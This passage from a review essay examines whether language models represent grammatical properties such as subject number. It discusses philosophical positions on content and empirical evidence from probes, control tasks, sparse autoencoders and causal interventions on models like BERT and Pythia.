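Fictionalists have a harder time explaining why a false statement would be reliable. Physicists know where the planetary picture of the atom goes wrong, so they know when to stop using it. A fictionalist about content should likewise be able to name an experiment in which the pretence would mislead a researcher. Without such an experiment, the only reason to call the statement a fiction would be a philosophical theory about what content requires.

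### Patterns that make prediction easier

Dennett's standard example is the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Some groups of five live cells, called gliders, return to the same shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. To find out where a glider will be after 400 steps on a grid of 200 by 200 cells, one could apply the rules to all 40,000 cells 400 times, 16 million applications in all. One could instead divide 400 by 4 and conclude that the glider will have moved 100 cells diagonally, if nothing gets in its way. Dennett thinks that gliders are real, even though the rules are only about cells.

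By Dennett's criterion in *Real Patterns* (1991), a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone has found that description. The description may have exceptions, provided that it is still shorter with a list of them added.

Suppose a language model completes a million sentences, about half with "are" and half with "is". Recording each choice separately takes a million bits, one per sentence. Suppose also that the rule "use the verb that agrees with the subject" has 20,000 exceptions. Identifying each exception by its sentence number takes 20 bits, so listing them all takes 400,000 bits. The rule therefore shortens the record if stating it, including instructions for finding subjects, takes fewer than 600,000 bits. That is about 75,000 characters of text, enough for a short grammar. If the choices were random, no rule would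 be likely to shorten the record.

A cruder rule, "agree with the nearest noun", might have 30,000 exceptions and save 400,000 bits. It also needs much less grammar, so it could be the better compression of these particular sentences. By Dennett's criterion both patterns can be real, and he accepted that people may describe the same behaviour by different patterns with no deeper fact that makes one of them right. However, the two rules make different predictions for sentences where the noun nearest the verb differs in number from the subject.

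On the real-patterns view, a statement about content can therefore be true even if no part of the mechanism matches it. A fact about the data makes the statement true, regardless of a theorist's purposes, whereas a fictionalist would treat the statement as false.

### In the language or in the head

Futrell and Mahowald call grammatical categories real patterns. They place these patterns at a higher level of description than the messy workings of the network, as everyday psychology places beliefs at a higher level than the workings of the brain. Nefdt and Ladyman (2026), in *The language of real patterns*, ask whether the patterns are regularities in what speakers and models produce or in the cognition that produces it.

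Nefdt and Ladyman also think that the Game of Life suggests the opposite arrangement, since its complexity emerges from simple, exact rules. If language is like that, formal grammar corresponds to the underlying rules rather than to emergent patterns such as gliders, and the statistics of usage emerge from those rules. They mention a third possibility, that grammars and language models are incompatible but useful models of the same thing, as in climate science. In that case, calling both descriptions of real patterns wouldn't unify them.

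Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that beliefs are a better analogy than the Game of Life. Dennett observed that people believe things they have never thought about, such as that the moon is not made of cheese. Probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to such a belief, but attributing it still helps to predict what someone will say. Futrell and Mahowald think the structures linguists have discovered plausibly work this way. They consider these structures explanatory rather than convenient fictions, even if they match no single mechanism in a brain or a network.

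This is a good answer to the point about the Game of Life, since a real pattern need not have simple foundations, but it leaves open where the patterns are. Futrell and Mahowald describe linguistic reality as messy "whether in human brains, language models, or as an abstract system", so the patterns could be in any of the three. The analogy also suits some claims about grammar better than others. A model's general grasp of agreement is like the belief about the moon, because it shows up in indefinitely many sentences and need not be stored anywhere as a rule. But the claim that the model is now treating "keys" as plural concerns one moment in processing one sentence, and it would be surprising if nothing in the activations corresponded to it.

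They also expect less tidy results than Millière, who hopes that interventions will reveal which algorithms language models use. They point out that an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there, and that researchers will not find neat algorithms in brains either. They argue that if linguistic competence required a circuit that implements a function exactly and without loss, people would lack it too.

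### How much of the dispute is verbal

Some of these disagreements may arise because people use "representation" to mean several things. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, and sort the uses into three levels.

At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At Level 2, the information must also be potentially usable, either because it is relevant to the system's goals or because later processes could read its format. Researchers commonly test for this with a linear probe. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state, and for language models Baker and colleagues ask for interventions that predictably change the output. They don't rank the levels. Level 3 excludes information that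 a system hasn't yet learned to use, and that information matters to someone studying how the system learns.

The levels differ in how they treat misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses who reaches to the wrong side of a cup. The person's visual states carry as much information about the cup's position as anyone else's, so nothing at Level 1 counts as a misrepresentation. At Level 3, one can look for the state that made the person reach as though the cup were somewhere else.

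At a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to place a sticker on a grid to show the level at which they think about representation and the level at which they publish. The answers varied, but nobody published at a higher level than they thought. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that confusion can arise when a researcher reports a Level 2 result with a Level 3 claim in mind, and readers respond to one or the other.

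Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, give an example where a change in the meaning of "representation" matters. Machine learning researchers had found that as models get larger, the geometry of their activations becomes more similar, and some took this as evidence that the models converge on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren accept that these comparisons are about representations in the engineering sense. But similar geometry doesn't determine what the activations are about, so anyone who draws the stronger conclusion has to explain what does.

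Baker and colleagues think that because there are so many legitimate concepts of representation, it matters less which states are *really* representations, but that one can still ask whether a system has the structure a given concept requires. This removes part of the dispute about grammar, because an error theorist has no reason to deny that activations represent number at Level 1 or Level 2. A probe may be enough to show that they do.

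If both sides stopped using the word "represents", they could still disagree about whether an activation that occurs with a singular subject is itself in error or only the resulting verb is. They could also disagree about whether training gives the activation a function that determines what it is about. Egan and a realist would disagree about whether two researchers with different purposes could both be right in attributing different contents to one state. The last two disagreements are philosophical and may not lead to different predictions.

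### Whether the middle positions hold

Egan and the idle-content error theorist agree about almost everything in the network. Both hold that its causal organisation and the facts about English explain the choice of verb, and that the content adds nothing to the explanation. But the error theorist also needs the premise that attributing a content presupposes that the content explains something. Egan can reject this premise, just as one can reject Mackie's premise about what moral statements presuppose.

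Whether this keeps the two views apart depends on what a researcher means. A researcher who says "plural" as shorthand for a positive value of h · d makes no mistake on Egan's view. But one who explains an incorrect verb by saying that the activation misrepresented the subject may well mean that the content explains the error. Egan would have to reply that the correlation explains it instead, and for claims of that kind her view differs from an error theory in little more than tone.

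Egan's position could also fail if even what a system computes depends on interpretation. A device whose output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage means 1, but "or" if high voltage means 0. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, thinks Egan has yet to explain how she would handle this indeterminacy while remaining a realist about computation. *Troubles with mathematical contents* (2022) likewise argues that mathematical contents are not determinate. This problem is more serious for brains than for language models, because engineers decided which electrical states in a computer stand for which numbers. A theorist who reports the value of h · d therefore isn't choosing an interpretation.

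How far the real-patterns view is from realism depends on which data contain the patterns, the question that Nefdt and Ladyman asked. If a table listed the right verb for every sentence of up to twenty words, its outputs would follow the rule of subject-verb agreement at least as well as a language model's do. The pattern in them would be just as real, but a realist would deny that anything in the table represents a grammatical subject. If the data consist only of outputs, error theorists can accept that grammatical structure is a real pattern, because they would be accepting only that the model writes grammatical English.

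If the data include activations and the results of changing them, the view moves much closer to realism. "This direction carries the subject's number" then has to summarise thousands of interventions, and the table would offer nothing similar to summarise. Futrell and Mahowald seem to want this stronger claim too. In the reply that separates patterns from mechanisms, they write that language models represent hierarchical structure, and they cite probes and interventions as evidence. They also say that the models' internal parses can be wrong, and a parse that can be wrong has content in the realist's sense.

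An error theorist can still propose a rival description that leaves out content. Nefdt and Ladyman note that, for Dennett, an entity has to play a non-redundant role in successful regularities to count as real. If a researcher can restate every regularity about representations as one about relays, which simply pass signals on, without making it longer, then content is redundant by Dennett's standard. The two descriptions are about equally short for an activation that responds only to plural subjects and affects only the verb. If the activation also controlled pronouns, the description that uses content would start to be shorter.

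### What one successful intervention would mean

Suppose an experimenter shifts the activation at "keys" from plural to singular along d, and the model then assigns "is" a higher probability than "are". All five positions can accept this result.

| Position | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Error theory | The experimenter has found a relay that affects the verb. To say that it represented a plural subject is either false or adds nothing to this. |
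| Fictionalism | The activation did not represent a plural subject, but the pretence that it did led to a correct prediction, so researchers should keep it. |
| Deflationary view | The experimenter has found a real vehicle and part of the function it helps to compute. "Plural subject" is a good gloss for someone interested in grammar, and other purposes may justify another. |
| Real patterns | One result is too little to compress. The statement about content is true if it summarises many such results more briefly than a list would. |
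| Realism | The model uses the activation to choose the verb. If training preserved the activation because it goes with plural subjects, it represented one, and after the shift it misrepresented "keys" as singular. |

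## What reading a feature out of activations shows

Someone has to find the direction d, usually with a probe, before an experimenter can shift the activation at "keys" along it. If the probe labels new sentences correctly, a realist will tend to say that the network has a feature for number and that the probe has found it. An error theorist can answer that the feature came from the analyst, who supplied the labels, chose the kind of probe and fitted it until it worked. Researchers have devised several controls to separate the network's contribution to a probe's success from the analyst's.

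### Parse trees as distances

The best-known probe for grammar tests for the structure of a whole sentence. In a dependency parse tree, every word except the main one links to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was", but "store", the word right before "was", is four links away. The verb agrees with the noun closest to it in the tree, even if other nouns are closer in the string.

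Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether activations reproduce these distances. Their structural probe is a single matrix B that multiplies each word's activation h. They fitted B to newspaper sentences with known parse trees so that, for any two words i and j,

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of links between i and j

The left side is the squared distance between the two words after the transformation. So "chef" and "was" should end up 1 apart, and "store" and "was" should end up 2 apart, because 2² is 4. Squaring makes an exact fit possible in principle. If each link in a tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the other steps, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of steps between them.

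For each new sentence, Hewitt and Manning drew the tree that connects all the words with the least total distance and counted how many of its links matched the correct parse. They tested two language models from 2018: ELMo, a recurrent network, and BERT, which learns by filling in missing words.

| What the tree comes from | Correct links |
|---|---|
| No activations: link each word to the next | 48.9% |
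| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT (large version), layer 15 | 82.5% |

The most informative comparison is between the untrained layer's 59.8% and ELMo's 77.0%. The two layers were equally wide, and Hewitt and Manning fitted the same kind of probe to the same labels for both, so the probe and labels can't explain the 17-point difference. Training must have made parse trees easier to read from the activations. But even on the untrained layer, the probe scored 11 points higher than linking neighbouring words, so a probe can recover part of a parse tree from a layer that has learned nothing.

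In the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt applied the probe to agreement, using four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The subject and verb stayed close together in BERT's activations, although the probe got other parts of the trees wrong. They stayed close even when Hewitt made the verb plural, which suggests that BERT was not simply matching the verb with a noun of the same number. However, four sentences are very few, and the verb was in BERT's input, whereas a model that predicts the next word has to produce the verb itself. Hewitt acknowledged that a probe shows only whether a model encodes grammar in a form the probe can extract, not whether the model has learned grammar. Researchers who still use structural probes are similarly careful. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026)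 describes its score for each grammatical relation as a measure of how "legible" the relation is.

### Probes that learn arbitrary labels

A probe with enough parameters could learn grammar from its labelled examples with little help from the network. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on labels that no network could have learned. One of their real tasks was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the matching control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "keys" might always be an adverb and "cabinet" always a verb. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

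Their other task was to find the word that each word depends on in the parse tree. In the control version, every occurrence of a given word was linked to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, again at random. They defined a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are the results for ELMo's first layer, with the probes' default settings:

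| Task and probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear probe | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parse-tree links, bilinear probe | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Parse-tree links, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The probe with a hidden layer learned arbitrary links slightly better than grammatical ones, so its 92.3% accuracy on grammatical links is poor evidence that ELMo organised its activations by grammar. Much of the hidden layer's capacity was unnecessary for labelling parts of speech. When Hewitt and Liang reduced the layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on that task fell by only 0.1 points, while accuracy on arbitrary labels fell from 92.8% to 80.6%.

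Selectivity can also change which layer of a network appears to contain more grammar. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer, 96.6% from its second, and 96.3% from an untrained layer. The second layer had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained one, even though its accuracy was barely higher than the untrained layer's. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are harder to recognise in the second layer, so a probe that succeeds there must be relying on something more general.

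Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when copied elsewhere. Activations early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 for a version of Llama and 0.263 for a version of Qwen.

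The control score used to calculate selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy in Hewitt and Liang's results shows that the same linear probe learned 71% of the arbitrary labels from ELMo's first layer, 65% from the second and 76% from the untrained one. These differences must come from the activations. In a more extreme case, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by giving the model a prompt. It scored 74.48% on arbitrary parts of speech, which would have made it the least selective probe in the study, although the other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity is thus a useful warning about powerful probes, but it doesn't measure how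 much of a feature belongs to the network.

### No more grammar than the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic problem. Harding's first criterion for representation is that activations carry information about a property, and Pimentel and colleagues proved that, under a mild assumption, this is true of almost any network. Let T be a grammatical property, S the sentence, and R the activations that the network computes from it. Then

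I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S)

The first inequality holds because the network computes R from S alone, and processing can lose information about T but not add any. The second holds if we assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations. One could then in principle recover the sentence from the activations, so the activations hold at least as much information about T as the sentence. The two quantities are therefore equal.

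The proof does not require the network to be trained. Random vectors would satisfy the assumption too, since two of them would almost never be identical. So if a perfect probe finds the subject's number in the activations for "The keys to the cabinet", this shows only that the words determine the subject's number, which is a fact about English rather than about the network.

Pimentel and colleagues objected to limiting probes for the sake of selectivity. They argued that a researcher estimating information should use the best probe available, because a weaker one gives a worse estimate. They also questioned why a probe should be penalised for memorising, given that speakers have to memorise words.

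"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" compares a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In English, 0.23 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech remained given the BERT activation, compared with 0.39 bits given the fastText vector. The difference is only 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in just five of eleven languages. In Turkish, its activations seemed to contain less information about parts of speech than the fastText vectors did. This is impossible in theory, because one can recover the word itself, and therefore its fastText vector, from the BERT activation. The estimated difference was negative because the probes had limited data to learn from. When the task was to name the grammatical relation between two linked words, BERT did better in all eleven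 languages, but by 12% at most.

This last result shows why the theorem is less damaging to probing than it sounds. Real probes measure how easily someone can extract a property with a given amount of data and computation, and training can change that. Pimentel and colleagues agree that future work should try to define ease of extraction. Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes one way to measure it, which is to count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is longer if a probe needs many examples or many parameters before it works.

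The dispute about representation, though, depends on how easily the network's later layers can extract the property, and an analyst's probe may not measure that well. Harding's plausible probes were meant to stand in for those layers. Without some restriction like this on which probes count, the information criterion excludes almost nothing, so an error theorist can accept that activations satisfy it without conceding anything about content.

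### Nonsense sentences

Even if a structural probe extracts something that training put there, what it extracts may not be grammar. A probe could guess many links between words from their meanings, since cabinets have keys and chefs run out of food. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They took English sentences with known parse trees and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with words from a set of 1,361 invented ones that had the right endings, which left the trees unchanged. They trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both the ordinary and the invented-word sentences.

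Performance fell for all three models tested: BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. One probe learned to pick out the correct links directly. Its score dropped by 15.4 percentage points on average, but with BERT's activations it still scored 20.4 points higher than with context-free word vectors.

They also tested Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, measuring how well its distances correlated with the true ones. They mainly compared the results with a baseline that ignores the words and always gives the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's correlation was 0.078 higher than this baseline's on ordinary sentences and 0.037 higher on nonsense. GPT-2's correlation on nonsense was 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

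Hall Maudslay and Cotterell left open the possibility that the models represent syntax. A probe trained on ordinary sentences may have learned to rely on meaning because it was available, and may have missed a purely grammatical structure that was also there. They wanted to train probes on nonsense too, but didn't have enough invented words. They also pointed out that these probes have little to get right, because they ignore the direction and type of each link. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without that information, but over a billion with it. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) introduced a "polar probe" to recover direction and type, and *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applied it more widely.

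The structural probe's drop in performance on nonsense is hard to reconcile with the view that it reads exactly what a model uses for agreement. White and Arase found that rare words barely affect how often models choose the grammatical sentence. If the probe depends on familiar words much more than the model's behaviour does, the two probably rely on partly different information. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and an invented word is stranger than a rare one.

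### Features nobody labelled

A possible response to doubts about labels is to do without them. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few ingredients at a time, with no information about grammar or anything else that people care about. Given an activation x, the usual version computes

z = TopK(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The matrix E turns x into a much longer list of numbers. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, and D builds an approximation x̂ from those k numbers. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Each number in z is called a latent. If a latent is active only at plural nouns, for instance, researchers may conclude that they have discovered a feature that was already in the model rather than created it themselves.

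An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have a language model interpret them. The model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes an explanation, such as "plural nouns". To test the explanation, researchers give it to a language model along with other passages in which some words are marked, and the model judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the latent. If its judgments are accurate, the explanation gets a high score.

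Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared autoencoders trained on the activations of a trained model with autoencoders trained on those of a model that has learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of language models with published weights, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each autoencoder kept 32 latents active at a time, and they scored 100 latents from each. They repeated this with several randomised versions of the models. One replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, another randomised everything except the trained input and output embeddings, and a third used Pythia's original weights from before training. As a control, they ran the trained model with each word's input vector replaced by random noise, drawn afresh every time the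 word appeared.

For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were near chance. In many settings, the autoencoders also reconstructed the randomised models' activations about as well as the trained models'. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier study that found a clear difference in one-layer networks. Another study found a clear difference for models of chess games. Heap and colleagues think this may be because chess concepts don't occur as sparsely as words do.

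The latents in the trained and randomised models differed, even though their scores were similar. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. A latent that is active only at the token "keys" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one equally active at eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers responded to more abstract properties. It stayed low in the randomised models, where many latents responded to only one or a few tokens, so explanations like "the word 'keys'" were correct and scored well. A random layer will often preserve the differences between word vectors, which allows an autoencoder to recover them.

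Grammatical subjects are harder to find this way. "Keys" is the subject in "The keys are lost" but the object in "She lost the keys", so a latent that detected plural subjects would have to activate on "keys" in the first sentence but not the second. A good score for "plural nouns" doesn't show that any latent makes this distinction.

In a well-known neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. An analysis that didn't correct for the thousands of comparisons involved found spots of apparent brain activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, applies the same warning to AI, with an untrained network in place of the salmon. If a method finds equally convincing features in trained and untrained networks, then finding them in the trained network is not evidence that training produced them.

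The results from Heap and colleagues are a problem for anyone who treats a latent as a representation merely because it is interpretable. Such a latent is at most a receptor in Ramsey's sense, which activates when a certain word appears. The results don't show that trained networks have no representations. Realists who accept Shea's theory can agree with all of them, because on that theory an untrained network represents nothing, however readable its activations are. It has no successful behaviour for the activations to explain.

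### What decoding leaves out

Conversely, a network may use a feature that common ways of analysing activations barely detect. When a network has learned to use a simple feature and a complex one equally well, the simple one can account for much more of the variation in its activations (Lampinen et al., *Representation biases*, 2025).

For example, suppose a layer encodes one feature as 3 or −3 along one direction, and another as 1 or −1 along a perpendicular direction. If later layers multiply these values by 0.5 and 1.5 respectively, both features affect the output equally, changing it by 1.5 either way. But the first feature accounts for 90% of the variation in the activations, because the squared values are 9 and 1. A summary that keeps the largest source of variation would describe the layer as almost entirely about the first feature, and the result of comparing the layer with a brain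 region would depend mostly on whether the region also encoded that feature.

One could object that this isn't a bias in the network. Reversing the first feature takes a larger disturbance than reversing the second, so the difference in size is real and may matter. Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this objection, but say that the *inferences* researchers draw from their usual analyses will be biased whatever one calls the difference.

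Some features can be invisible to a linear probe even when they are easy for the network to use. Suppose that a layer has no direction for the subject's number but holds two values. One, r, is 1 for questions and 0 for statements. The other, m, is 1 for plural statements and singular questions, and 0 for singular statements and plural questions. Then the subject is plural exactly when m and r differ. If one plots the four cases as the corners of a square, the plural ones are at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the singular ones. A linear probe will therefore fail to find number. The network, however, needs only one more layer to compute

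ReLU(m − r) + ReLU(r − m)

which is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones. Geiger and colleagues' equality network compares its inputs in the same way.

Lampinen and colleagues' most extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. Addition modulo 113 gives a simple example. To add 50 and 80 secretly, someone first adds a random key to each, say 31 and 97, which gives 81 and 64 (177 minus 113). The computer adds these and gets 32 (145 minus 113). Someone who has the keys then subtracts their sum, which is 15 modulo 113, and gets the right answer, 17. If each key is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 112, then so is each encrypted number, regardless of the original number. Nobody could therefore discover from the computer's states alone which numbers it added.

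Practical schemes for computing on encrypted values reuse one key and allow operations besides addition. The encrypted values then contain the original information, but extracting it without the key would take an infeasible amount of computation. This is an extreme case of the difference Pimentel and colleagues drew between containing information and making it easy to extract.

These examples weaken any inference from what can be read out of a network to how the network works. An explanation based on a model's most prominent features may leave out others that matter just as much, and failing to find a feature doesn't show that the model doesn't use it. Ramsey, Stich and Garon conceded that a hidden encoding of separate beliefs was possible, and encryption is a case in which such an encoding certainly exists.

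Language models differ from the encrypted computer, which an error theorist might still cite as an example of computation without content. The computer's states are the same whether 81 encrypts 50 with the key 31 or 51 with the key 30, so what they stand for depends on a key that somebody else holds. A language model, however, has to produce a readable verb at the end. If it kept the subject's number in scrambled form, its later layers would have to unscramble it before the model could give "are" a higher probability than "is". The key would then be part of the network, and would determine which activations go with plural subjects whether or not any researcher discovered it.

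An intervention can also work when decoding fails. If someone without the keys changes the encrypted 81 to 82, the decrypted answer changes from 17 to 18, even though that person doesn't know which numbers the computer was adding.

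## What happens when a grammatical feature is altered

Unlike a probe, an intervention can show whether an activation affects the choice of verb, but realists need to show more than an effect. If an activation represents a plural subject, reversing it should make the model choose verbs as though the subject were singular, without changing anything that doesn't depend on number.

### Reversing the subject's number

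In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) tested this on BERT. They hid the main verb in sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy" and compared the probabilities it gave to "is" and "are".

To find where BERT keeps number, they collected 4,000 activations from the position of the subject and trained a linear probe to separate singular from plural. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction b₁. They then erased whatever the activations contained along b₁ and trained a second probe on the remainder, which gave a direction b₂ at right angles to the first. In their main results they used eight such directions, out of the 768 dimensions in each activation. An activation h has a coordinate λ = h · b along each direction, and they altered it as follows:

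h̃ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ₈b₈)

The number α sets the strength of the change. If a coordinate is 1.5, then α = 1 erases it by setting it to 0, α = 2 changes it to −1.5, and α = 5 changes it to −6. Hao and Linzen tried 2, 3 and 5, and mainly report the results for 5, which had the largest effect.

Hao and Linzen then ran the remaining layers and counted how often BERT still gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. Accuracy should fall to about 50% if the alteration had merely destroyed information about number, and towards 0% if it had reversed the number. It fell from 91.7% to 15.4% when they altered every position in layer 8. In 2021, Ravfogel and colleagues, who developed the technique, had changed accuracy by no more than 35 percentage points.

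The experiment also shows where BERT holds the information about number. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" marks the subject as singular, and altering the activation there, in any layer up to the sixth, brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" is singular too. Altering the activation at "author" made no difference in this case, even when Hao and Linzen also altered the one at "admires". They conclude that BERT had spread the information over other positions. In the top layers, directions found at the subject had no effect, but directions found at the hidden verb reduced accuracy to 7.6% in the last layer. So the claim that the activation at the subject represents its number is true, if at all, only for certain layers and sentences.

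Hao and Linzen repeated the experiment on 25 copies of BERT trained from different random starting points and got similar results. They also checked for side effects by altering words other than nouns and verbs. Altering these words along the eight number directions didn't make BERT any worse at predicting them, while altering them along eight random directions multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts, by 52.8 on average. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the alteration multiplies each coordinate by −4, which hardly changes the activation of a word like "happy" if its coordinates along the number directions are near zero.

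### Removing a feature altogether

Three years earlier, in *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) had asked the simpler question of whether BERT gets worse at predicting words when it loses a grammatical property. They removed directions from BERT's last layer until no linear probe could predict the property better than by always guessing the most common label. They tested parts of speech, grammatical relations and phrase boundaries, but not subject number.

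Removing anything from an activation may do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions. These are the results when BERT had to predict a hidden word:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction: intact | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 240 | 84.4% | 57.0% | 54.6% | 33.3% |
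| Part of speech, 45 classes | 675 | 78.3% | 57.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 85.5% | 57.7% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Grammatical relation | All | 71.2% | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Probes identified the start of a phrase about as accurately as they identified the 12 parts of speech, although always guessing the most common label would have been right more often for phrase starts (59%) than for parts of speech (32%). But removing the parts of speech lowered BERT's score by 24 points, while removing phrase starts lowered it by less than one. This is good evidence that a network can contain a feature that it doesn't use, at least from the altered layer onwards. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

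The last row shows how the method can fail. Probes found traces of grammatical relations in so many directions that removing those directions left nothing, so the experiment can't show whether BERT uses the relations. The researchers then restored the erased labels and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered for both sets of parts of speech but reached only 20.5% for grammatical relations, evidently because the erasure had also removed much other information.

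Reversing a feature is more informative than removing it for the dispute about content. If erasing grammatical number from BERT's activations reduced its accuracy on agreement to 50%, the cause could be damage to other information, as Harding feared. But such damage would rarely make a model choose the wrong verb 85% of the time.

### One direction for several constructions

"I know who the man liked" is a complete sentence, but "I know that the man liked" needs an object, such as "him". In the first sentence, "who" stands in for the object missing after "liked". Linguists call "who" a filler and the missing position a gap. A cleft sentence such as "It was the boy that the man liked" looks different but has the same kind of dependency, with "the boy" as the filler. If a model has a state that means roughly "a filler has appeared but its gap has not", changing that state should have the same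 effect in both constructions.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested this with seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and clefts. They used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which gave similar results. For each experiment they looked for a single direction a. Let s be the activation from a sentence with a filler and b the activation at the same position in a matching sentence without one. They replaced b with

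b + (s · a − b · a)a

If s · a is 4 and b · a is 1, the swap adds 3a to b, which changes b's coordinate along a from 1 to 4 and leaves everything at right angles to a the same. Given "I know that the man liked", the model should then predict a full stop rather than "him".

Hao and Linzen took their directions from probes, but Boguraev and colleagues adjusted the direction a until the swap changed the output as they wanted. Its success on the training constructions is therefore unsurprising. The more interesting test was to train it on six constructions and try it on the seventh.

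One control was subject-verb agreement, which also connects distant words but involves no gap. The other compared verbs that need an object, such as "liked", with verbs that don't, such as "ran". There the model again predicts either "him" or a full stop, but no filler is involved, so a direction that simply favoured full stops should work too. In sentences with one clause, the filler-gap constructions responded significantly more strongly than either control at every position.

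The size of the effect depended on where they made the swap, on whether the construction was one of those used for training, and on whether the fillers matched in animacy, meaning that both were people ("who") or both were things ("what"). The coefficients they report for the smallest model imply the following averages, measured as the log odds ratio in favour of the new continuation:

| Position of the swap | Trained construction, same animacy | Trained construction, different animacy | New construction, same animacy | New construction, different animacy |
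|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Verb before the gap | 11.6 | 7.1 | 10.8 | 6.8 |

At the verb, altering the feature has almost as strong an effect in a new construction as in a familiar one. Whether the filler is a person or a thing matters much more. The simplest realist account does not easily explain this, because the usual grammar of gaps treats "who" and "what" alike. Boguraev and colleagues compare the result to an effect in people, who are more likely to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered if some of the words are the same.

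Directions learned from one-clause sentences transferred less well to sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". They worked on the opening words, which are the same in both kinds of sentence, but their effect weakened from "said" onwards and recovered at "liked". If the model stored the filler "who" until it reached the gap after "liked", the effect should not weaken in the middle, although the model may store the filler in some other direction there.

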